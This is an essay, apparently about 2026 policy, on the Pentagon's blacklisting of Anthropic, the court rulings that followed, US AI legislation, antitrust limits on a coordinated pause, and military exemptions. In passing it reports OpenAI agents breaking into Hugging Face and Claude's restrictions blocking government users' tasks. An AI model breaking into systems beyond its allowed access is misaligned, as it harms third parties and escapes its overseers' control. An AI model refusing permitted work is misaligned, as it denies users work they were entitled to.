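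Contractors still had reason to be careful, because the Pentagon can quietly decline to renew a contract with a company that displeases it. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it at least half its revenue from defence contractors and other customers linked to the Pentagon, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Its own Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, so the larger threat was that other companies would stop dealing with it.

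### Two courts disagree

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review designations under the 2018 law. The California court heard the other claims. It suspended the measures challenged there on 26 March, and on 27 August it ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

The California court found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. It also found that the older law covered covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had argued openly over a contract. The Pentagon had first claimed that the company might shut Claude off during an operation, but dropped the claim after Anthropic showed that it had no access to models on military systems. Michael had written the risk assessment while negotiating with the company,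 although the Pentagon's rules gave that job to its intelligence office. The judge added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, and contrasted a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company with interference in an active war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. A disagreement over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would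 work when needed. The third judge, Karen Henderson, concluded that the law did not authorise the designation.

The California court had considered similar evidence and found it weak. The refusals it examined came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which a civilian health agency was using. An Anthropic executive had reportedly questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection. At the hearing in May, one of the majority judges called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The description is accurate, but the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other companies' models, including those replacing it.

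The courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted, which matters to any company that wants to campaign for limits on AI. The D.C. Circuit's majority, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), noted that Anthropic had publicly called for safeguards for years and still won a contract in July 2025. Amodei published another long essay about safeguards in January 2026, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only after he rejected its terms, so the majority concluded that the contract dispute was the cause. The California court replied, in effect, that the Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years and imposed the penalties a day after Amodei criticised it in public.

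The timing doesn't show whether the government penalised Anthropic for rejecting the contract or for criticising the Pentagon, because Amodei's statement of 26 February did both. The severity of the penalty suggests that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic, since it could have ended the relationship without trying to cut the company off from other firms. But there is little evidence that it was punishing Anthropic for supporting AI regulation in general. Amodei made that accusation in a leaked internal memo, but he was not a neutral source.

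The two rulings concern different laws, so the second did not overturn the first. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

A week later, 17 former officials filed a brief supporting a rehearing. They included Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, both former national security advisers to Democratic presidents, though Vincent describes the group as bipartisan. They argued that the Pentagon had announced the punishment before preparing a justification, and that the ruling would let future administrations punish any company that fell out of favour. They also wrote that the Pentagon had never explained why it should be able to conduct mass surveillance at home.

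The full court had still not announced a decision by 20 November, when Lawfare published *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026). Morse predicted that the judges would probably rehear the case, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Who took over the work

Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. It said the agreement included safeguards, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo. Hegseth had already told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised the same concerns.

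Palantir had to replace Claude in the Maven Smart System. In September, Michael said the company had finished this work "months ago", and that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the switch had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). By then the Pentagon was using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

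Both men had reason to play down any difficulties. Michael had led the talks that failed, and Palantir sells customers the ability to switch between models. One anonymous official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. However, the official attributed the difference to restrictions on GenAI.mil, where users could not build AI agents, and did not say that the replacement models were worse.

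In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to remove all Anthropic products by 1 September, before the Pentagon's own deadline, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026), a Taiwanese account of a Breaking Defense story. The Air Force reportedly reversed the instruction within a month.

Contractors do not seem to have asked for the ban, and many feared it. TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026) supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit on behalf of four technology trade groups. The groups had told the California court that the ban led to cancelled contracts and that their members, who include government contractors, feared similar treatment. Former defence secretary Leon Panetta and a group of former heads of the armed services also supported the company. So did some employees of OpenAI and Google, speaking for themselves, while their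 employers took over Anthropic's work. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* describes the institute's brief as the only outside one in that court to support the government.

Government agencies disagreed too. In April, news reports said that the NSA had begun using Mythos even though it is part of the Pentagon. The White House budget office was preparing to let other agencies use it. On 17 April, senior White House officials and Amodei discussed working together on Mythos, seven weeks after Trump wrote that the government would never do business with Anthropic again.

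Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later called the dispute a "kerfuffle" and said Anthropic was back on the government's side. According to Claims Journal, Michael replied that he was glad the company had "fixed their issues with the rest of the government", but that the Pentagon's needs were different.

The best explanation for the split is that some agencies could replace Anthropic's models more easily than others. Maven's users had several good alternatives to Claude, but the NSA apparently did not think it had an equal substitute for Mythos. The military-industrial complex therefore did not follow a single policy, even when the president and the defence secretary had publicly committed to one. Yet every agency involved wanted capable AI models, and they disagreed about which company should supply them and on what terms.

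### Who should set the terms?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". There is a reasonable argument about democracy behind the rhetoric. Voters can replace a president, and Congress can change the law or withhold money, but the public has no similar control over Amodei. If every supplier set its own moral conditions, commanders would have to track what each program allowed, and a company might change its interpretation of its conditions in the middle of a war. Michael says Anthropic told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. The America First Policy Institute adds that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage.

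This argument supports the Pentagon's refusal to sign Anthropic's contract much better than it supports the punishment. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier, which would have ended any veto. Companies are also normally free to decide what they sell. But the Pentagon has a good answer to Amodei's complaint that surveillance law is out of date, which is that Congress should update it and a software company should not write its own version.

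By the same reasoning, the Pentagon should accept a limit on AI that Congress passes and the president signs, because "all lawful purposes" would then exclude whatever the law prohibited. It could still fight the bill before it passed, as the Joint Chiefs fought the landmine ban.

### A supplier's terms and a law for everyone

The Pentagon could drop Anthropic because rival developers were ready to replace it. A cap on training would bind those rivals too, so the Pentagon would have more reason to oppose it but could not escape it by changing suppliers. It also could not blacklist every leading developer and still have frontier models. It would have to persuade Congress or the president. In the Anthropic dispute it did not need Congress, and Trump took its side before the deadline passed.

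The restrictions also limited the use of AI, not its development. The Pentagon might oppose a cap on development for different reasons, or feel less strongly about it.

The dispute is stronger evidence that a single company cannot restrain the military for long. Anthropic's two restrictions applied to its work for the Pentagon from 2024 until early 2026. The company then lost that work because of them, and the military got similar models from its rivals. A company that expects the same outcome has little reason to hold out alone, which is an argument for rules that bind all developers at once.

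Fear of similar treatment might also deter companies from asking for such rules. In a brief to the California court, 38 people who work in AI warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. But in September the heads of OpenAI and xAI, two of the companies that had taken over Anthropic's work, publicly supported Anthropic's call for a slowdown. They presumably did not expect the Pentagon to punish them for this the way it had punished Anthropic for refusing its terms.

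## AI legislation in Congress, 2025 and 2026

Unlike Anthropic's contract terms, which bound only Anthropic, an act of Congress can bind every developer. Members of Congress proposed several such acts in 2025 and 2026, but the AI measure they fought over hardest would have stopped states from making their own rules.

### The ban on state AI laws

Congress had passed no general law on AI, so some states wrote their own. In May 2025 the House passed Trump's main tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The clause was the top priority of large technology companies such as Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks also supported it.

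Opposition to the ban was unusually broad. Cheddar's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban* lists the Heritage Foundation, children's safety groups, Republican governors and attorneys general, Democrats and even some technology companies. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, first tried to weaken the ban and then joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, in a motion to remove it. The Senate approved the motion 99 to 1 on 1 July. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* notes that even Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican behind the Senate's version, voted to remove it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since the ban still seemed to have a chance a few hours earlier and its supporters gained nothing by voting to keep it once it was going to lose.

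Supporters of the ban tried again in November, this time through the defence bill for fiscal 2026. Jones's *Inside the AI power play that nearly slipped into the NDAA* describes an "extraordinary push" by the White House, technology companies and allied lawmakers. Trump argued that without a single federal standard China would "easily catch us in the AI race", The Washington Stand reported. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, blamed "Big Tech" in a letter urging colleagues to oppose the whole defence bill, which he expected to contain the ban (Office of Senator Markey, 2025). The negotiators left the ban out, despite support from Trump and leading Republicans, according to MeriTalk.

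Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In Congress, the proposed override of state laws shrank from ten years to three in a June 2026 draft, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). No ban had passed by December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) points out that the three most serious federal bills on frontier AI would all leave stronger state laws in force.

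Technology companies led this fight and lost it twice, even though the president supported them. They used the argument about China, but neither the Pentagon nor the weapons makers played a leading part.

### Why AI measures end up in the defence bill

Most of the successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has come through the annual defence bill, according to Kraus (2026) in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than six decades, while most other bills never get a final vote. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Members with stalled bills therefore try to attach them to the defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026),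 released on 8 December, also contains acts on water projects, forests and the State Department.

This gives the armed services committees power over subjects that have little to do with the military. They write the first draft, can reject additions, and negotiate the final text. In June, the House committee rejected amendments on data centres (Picon and Davidson, 2026, *House panel rejects data center, offshore drilling amendments to NDAA*). In the Senate, the committee's leaders also put together a "manager's amendment", a package of proposals they have agreed to accept.

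When a proposal falls under another committee's jurisdiction, the committees that write the defence bill usually ask that committee's leaders to approve it. So the judiciary committees can stop a clause on antitrust law, and the commerce committees can stop one on state AI rules. An addition that many members strongly oppose can also endanger the whole bill, as Markey threatened in his letter. It is therefore much easier to keep a proposal out of the bill than to get one in.

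In 2025 the Senate's defence bill contained a measure that would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before Chinese ones. Nvidia, which makes most of those chips, lobbied against the measure, and the negotiators dropped it. In July 2026 three more bills on chips and chipmaking equipment were included in the manager's amendment, according to an article republished by the Office of Senator Banks (2026). Supporters of these limits on selling AI chips to China were mostly worried about Chinese military power, and the main corporate opponent was a commercial supplier.

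### The FRONTIER Act

The draft of June 2026 came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with five original cosponsors, including Trahan and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require large developers to publish information about their models, submit to independent audits, report serious incidents and keep assessing the risk of a catastrophe. It would place lighter duties on smaller developers and would not cap training.

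After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, some members wanted the FRONTIER Act to go further. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was asking for new language on containment and a committee vote in September. By early December, Trahan had published a stronger version without Obernolte's name on it, though she said they were still talking. Two rival proposals had also appeared. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in how far they go.

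| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would test models | Main power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organisations | Blocking dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organisations | A licence before any advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

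The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a cap on training. It would let CAISI, the government's testing office, set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, such as computing power. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow the office to ban fully automated AI research. But most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which could be too late if Amodei's estimate of the danger is right.

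The House had held no floor vote on any of these proposals by early December, and bills that have not passed die when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The parties had reasons to wait. In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that Democrats feared Republicans would force through their own bill after the November elections. Democrats then won control of the Congress that begins in January, so they had less reason to accept a compromise in December. This looks more like ordinary inaction and a dispute over how strict the rules should be than a victory for an organised military opponent.

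Without waiting for Congress, the executive branch's new Super Intelligence Force, led by the Director of National Intelligence, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### Limits on military AI

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also reached Congress. In March 2026 Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, introduced a bill to restrict autonomous killing and the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance, and to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons. Anthropic had refused to yield to the Pentagon on the first two issues.

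The defence bill was the obvious place for such limits. The committees' drafts for fiscal 2027 contain provisions on autonomous weapons policy and on how the Pentagon buys AI, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. MeriTalk reported that the House committee's draft would also set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and weaknesses. The fiscal 2026 law created a committee of senior Pentagon officials to plan for advanced AI and ordered a common method for assessing the models the department uses. Most of these measures require the Pentagon to study or report something, and they forbid very little.

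Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, both members of the Armed Services Committee, later proposed a similar bill. In *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, Vincent (2026) reports that it would apply to companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth $100 million or more. They would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours, and worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of finding that the behaviour is material. Every 90 days, they would also have to confirm that their earlier reports were still correct. The Pentagon would know more about its suppliers and could still use their models for all lawful purposes.

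The public evidence of who fought stricter limits on military AI is too thin to conclude that the Pentagon made Congress choose reporting over prohibition. Hegseth wanted no supplier to impose limits, and he would probably dislike a statute that did so. But members of these committees had been willing to defy the department on other matters, and they may have preferred mild measures without any pressure. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, interprets both chambers' drafts as efforts to check the Pentagon's power over policy.

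None of the proposals for fiscal 2027 had become law by 8 December. That day the House and Senate released versions of the defence bill that still differed, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026).

### Why competitors may not simply agree to slow down

If Congress does nothing, AI companies could in principle agree to limit themselves, but American antitrust law makes that risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually judge an agreement between competitors by weighing its benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn a few kinds automatically, including agreements to limit output. If all the bakers in a town agree to bake fewer loaves, that raises the price of bread, just as agreeing to charge more would.

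Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a joint pause has the same form, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products. He doubts that safety concerns would make it lawful even if a court did weigh benefits and harms. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public. The Court held that Congress had already decided competition was good, and that an industry could not defend itself by arguing that competition was too dangerous. Felstead accepts that a court might treat a catastrophic risk from AI differently, but no company can count on that.

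The more effective a coordinated pause is, the more legal risk it carries. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If one model fails, its developer stops work on it and tells the others, who stop work on similar models until everyone has met a safety standard. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is little legal risk, but also little reason to expect the others to follow. If the companies promise to stop, inspect one another and punish cheating, the pause might work, but those terms would also prove to a court that they had an agreement. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still reduce another company's output.

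Losing such a case could be expensive, because successful private plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. Suppose a court found that an unlawful pause had cost each of 20 million subscribers $2 a month for a year. Their losses would total $480 million, and the companies would owe three times that, or $1.44 billion. State attorneys general can also sue, so a federal promise of leniency would not remove the risk.

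On 18 September 2026, days after Amodei's call for a slowdown, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development. The case looks weak based on what is publicly known. Similar statements by several executives are not enough to prove an agreement, and the Supreme Court has long protected competitors who jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would restrict competition. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Private messages between the companies could strengthen the case. Even a weak case gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep its executives out of further meetings with competitors.

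A law that ordered developers to stop at a certain point would avoid most of this, because developers who obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead calls such a law the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

### The exemption in the defence bill

The other solution is for Congress to permit an agreement. In June, Latta, an Ohio Republican, proposed an amendment to the House defence bill that would have done so (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). On 13 July, Schiff and Banks filed a nearly identical amendment in the Senate, printed in full in the Congressional Record. Their amendment would let companies share information about serious AI risks, including help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control and models that improve themselves dangerously. It would also let them coordinate on "delaying or otherwise limiting" the development, training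 or release of AI.

Companies would first have to give the attorney general written notice of the risk and the restriction they proposed. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that safety was their only purpose. They would not have to join a slowdown or stay in one.

The exemption offers weak protection for a slowdown that the president opposes, because the administration could remove that protection without asking Congress. The attorney general, whom the president appoints, could ask a court to stop the coordination. The amendment also denies protection if the attorney general decides that the companies are acting in bad faith or otherwise "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". The notices would be secret, so the public might not learn what the companies had agreed to.

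Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a place for the exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. But the Senate did not take up the bill that summer, and its leaders withdrew the motion to begin debate on 23 July (BillTrack50, 2026). The delay affected the entire bill, so it is not evidence that anyone had defeated the exemption. No exemption had become law by 8 December.

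The clearest opposition came from the administration, which gave an economic reason. AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, meaning that the leading companies wanted protection from competitors. Donald Rumsfeld had said much the same of large chemical companies in 1997. The worry is reasonable. Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November also opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance would help companies share safety research more than it would help them agree to stop training.

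### Lobbyists and election money

Companies that lobby Congress must report how much they spend and which subjects they raise, but not how much they spend on each subject. The records therefore allow a rough comparison but can't show what anyone paid to fight a particular AI bill.

William Hartung and Stephen Semler, in *Profits of War* (2025), counted about 950 arms industry lobbyists in 2024. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted more than 3,400 people who lobbied on AI in 2023, of whom about a fifth, or roughly 700, worked for the technology industry. The technology figure includes only people who lobbied on AI, while the arms figure includes lobbyists on every issue, from submarines to tax. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the years and methods differ and many lobbyists have clients in both industries.

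Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while Lockheed Martin has usually reported between $12 million and $15 million a year. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported only about $3 million in 2025, so the lobbying money comes more from the large technology companies than from the specialised AI developers.

Defence contractors and technology companies mostly asked for different things. The contractors wanted the usual funding for their programmes, and they also wanted to keep control of repair data and keep paying shareholders. Microsoft and Meta wanted Congress to override state AI laws, Nvidia wanted to keep selling chips abroad, and some AI developers wanted permission to coordinate on safety.

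Commercial AI money also went into elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes a patchwork of state AI rules, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored a state AI safety law. Meta paid for a separate campaign. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Even without Meta's spending, these early sums favoured the opponents of regulation by about six to one.

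The money did not get them the law they wanted. After the elections, the leading proposals were tougher on developers and more permissive toward state laws than the June draft had been. The money may have scared individual legislators away from stricter bills, but that would be hard to detect.

### Defence interests or commercial ones?

The visible corporate resistance to AI rules came mainly from commercial interests. Technology companies led the campaign against state laws, and investors in AI funded most of the known election spending against regulation. Some of the most important supporters of restraint sit on the armed services committees. Senator Banks cosponsored the exemption that would permit a slowdown, and Jacobs, who sits on the House committee, cosponsored the SAFE AI Act. They would probably not have done so if the members of these committees shared a firm interest in preventing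 any restraint.

The two kinds of interest sometimes overlap. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in Anduril and Shield AI, and another early backer of Leading the Future, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir. For an investor who owns shares in both weapons and chatbots, one campaign donation can serve both interests. Still, state laws on chatbots and consumer protection barely affect the sale of autonomous aircraft, so the commercial motive explains this spending better.

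Defenders of the pessimistic claim can reasonably reply that the Pentagon and its contractors did not need to fight. No bill that would cap training came close to passing, the president had rejected a slowdown, and the 99–1 vote concerned state laws that never threatened a weapons programme. The SAFE AI Act would be a better test because it could slow the models the Pentagon plans to buy, but its sponsors published it only at the start of December and have not yet formally introduced it.

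## Would exempting the military remove its opposition?

If Congress considered a bill to cap AI training, the bill's sponsors could try to win over the Pentagon by exempting the military. The European Union exempted military uses from the AI Act, its general AI law, adopted in 2024.

### The European exclusion

*Article 2* of the European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a government or a private company does the work. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change that wording.

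The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, excluded purely military systems, but national governments wanted a wider exclusion. Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025), in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, drew on more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors. On 18 November 2022 the French representative said that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria later supported France. A source in the European Parliament told Maggiore and colleagues that the fight had been one of the toughest, "and we lost it". Judging by the documents, France and its supporters cared more about surveillance by police and border authorities than about weapons.

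In late 2022 the exclusion was only the governments' negotiating position. They and the Parliament settled it in the final stages of their talks, according to Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), and the last round began on 6 December 2023. A few weeks earlier, the law had nearly failed over a commercial dispute, in which France and Germany argued that it would hurt their AI companies, such as France's Mistral. According to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, a parliamentary adviser would at one point have put the law's chances at 10 percent or less. Unlike the security dispute, which was about the law's scope, the commercial dispute threatened the whole law.

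The EU AI Act is a weak test of whether an exemption wins military consent. Even the first draft excluded military systems, so nobody found out how hard defence ministries would have fought without the exclusion. The exclusion also had a legal basis, since the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, as Verfassungsblog points out. The Act does not cap AI training, so European armies had much less to lose from it than the Pentagon would from a cap.

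### What an exemption is supposed to do

The argument for an exemption is that the Pentagon opposes a limit on AI because it expects the limit to weaken the armed forces. If the law exempted the military, the Pentagon would have no reason to oppose it, its allies on the armed services committees could vote for it, and the civilian limit would pass. An exemption would also weaken the argument that a limit would help China, because the military could keep developing AI while civilian companies waited.

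The United States has used concessions like this to win consent before. An assurance about tear gas helped bring the chemical weapons treaty to a vote in 1997, and the nuclear laboratories accepted a permanent test ban once the government was paying for a substitute for testing. An exemption also looks cheaper than that substitute, since Congress would only have to add a clause.

The argument assumes that the harm to the military would come from the law itself, which is true of some limits on AI but not others.

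| Design | What the Pentagon would lose |
|---|---|
| A cap on all frontier training | Every more capable model that developers would otherwise have built, and any lead over China that depended on those models |
| The same cap with a military exemption | The supply of new commercial models, unless it paid for its own |
| A limit on military uses alone | Freedom to use AI for the prohibited tasks, while models kept improving |

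Under a cap on all frontier training, the Pentagon could keep its existing models and connect them to new data and software. A cap of a few months might do it little harm, because it takes time to put any model to use. A cap of several years would do much more harm, especially if Chinese developers kept training new models. The Pentagon would probably oppose even a short cap, for fear that Congress would extend it.

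An exemption cannot help with a limit on military uses, because it would cancel the limit. The Pentagon's loss would depend on which uses Congress restricted. Congress could, for example, require a person to spend half an hour checking each target before a strike. During Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran, American forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 342 a day. Checking them would have taken 171 hours of work a day, which 22 people could have done in eight-hour shifts, and that is few people for a military with three million personnel. The same rule would be unworkable for defences against incoming missiles or drones, where operators may have only seconds. The Pentagon might fight even a rule that was easy to follow, since it broke with Anthropic over two restrictions that it said it had no wish to violate.

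### The military buys civilian models

The cap with a military exemption is the hardest case to judge, because the Pentagon would be free to train its own frontier models but currently buys them instead from companies that the cap would restrict.

This dependence is recent. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when Trump returned to office, and that they relied on what one official called "homebrew, bespoke models" from military laboratories. By September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's three million personnel had used the commercial models on GenAI.mil, and about 500,000 were using them almost daily. A day later, Graham reported more than two million users in one week, which does not match Harper's figure, but on either count most of the workforce has tried the platform. The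 Pentagon also plans to put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks.

GenAI.mil began mainly as a tool for office work, but commercial models are also used in combat through Maven, Palantir's battlefield software. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, more than twice the pace of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Returning to the older methods would therefore be difficult.

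These figures show how much the military uses commercial AI, not how much it would lose if the models stopped improving. The models already on GenAI.mil are probably good enough for many office tasks. But the Pentagon plans for better models to keep arriving. Its January strategy requires it to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release. If a civilian cap stopped those releases, the Pentagon would have no new releases to adopt.

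In May the Pentagon raised the number of companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. That protects it against losing one supplier, although Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, think it is still unclear whether the Pentagon has found an adequate replacement for Claude. Having eight suppliers would not help if the same cap applied to all of them.

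### What it would cost to go it alone

An exempt Pentagon could commission its own frontier models, but it would lose a large subsidy from civilian customers. Suppose a new model costs $5 billion to develop. The Pentagon's contracts with the leading developers were worth up to $200 million each, or 4 percent of that sum, and businesses and the public would cover most of the rest. If the law allowed only military use, the Pentagon would have to pay the full $5 billion. It could afford this on a budget of about $1 trillion, but it would also need researchers to build the model.

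The military would need computing power too. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said the department cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres. The Pentagon has asked Congress to fund "AI Arsenal", a programme of data centres that the government would own and contractors would run. For now the department lacks enough computing power even to run models, and its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said, "We don't have the capacity."

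The effect of an exemption would therefore depend heavily on its wording. The European clause covers systems used "exclusively" for military or security purposes, so a supplier that sells the same system to a police force must follow the Act. According to Verfassungsblog, companies that serve both markets would probably need two versions, and the military version might not be profitable. An American cap with the same exemption would give the Pentagon very little, because nearly all the frontier models it uses also have civilian users.

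Congress could instead exempt any training run a company carries out under a military contract. If the company could sell the resulting model to everyone, every developer would want such a contract and the cap would restrain nobody. If it could not, the government would have to keep the model and the methods behind it out of the company's civilian products, even though the same engineers would probably work on both the military model and those products.

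The government is also making civilian and military computing harder to separate. *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in November the Army offered land at nine bases to companies that would build commercial data centres there with their own power supply. A regulator would have to decide whether to exempt an entire commercial data centre on an Army base or only some of its computers.

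An exemption would probably end military opposition to rules on consumer products. It might also end opposition to a rule requiring a licence before a model's public release, provided the Pentagon could use the model while officials were still testing it. It would not end opposition to a training cap unless Congress also paid for a military programme to replace the models that companies could no longer train. AI developers and older contractors might both welcome that programme, and the cap might then pass, but the government would be paying for the kind of training it had forbidden everyone else to do.

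### Moving the danger into secret programmes

In the recent debate over when to build superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people in nearly every field, critics of a pause have warned that a national-security exemption would push the most advanced work out of civilian companies and into the military. Researchers and chips that civilian developers could no longer use would go to the military, the only customer that could still legally employ them. The work would then lean further towards destructive uses, with less public oversight and perhaps weaker efforts to make the models do what people intend. A small group that controlled such a model might also use it to seize power.

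Secrecy would make accidents harder to learn from. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, outsiders found out because the victim was another company and OpenAI published an account. A classified programme might disclose nothing about a similar accident. The Pentagon has already become less open about its AI work. Vincent's *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) reported that the website of the renamed Super Intelligence Office listed only two officials and that spokespeople would not confirm who ran Maven. A September order told all federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", so the new name does not mean that the office is building superintelligence. But its stated mission is "decisive military superiority", according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), and that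 mission would give it good reason to use an exemption fully.

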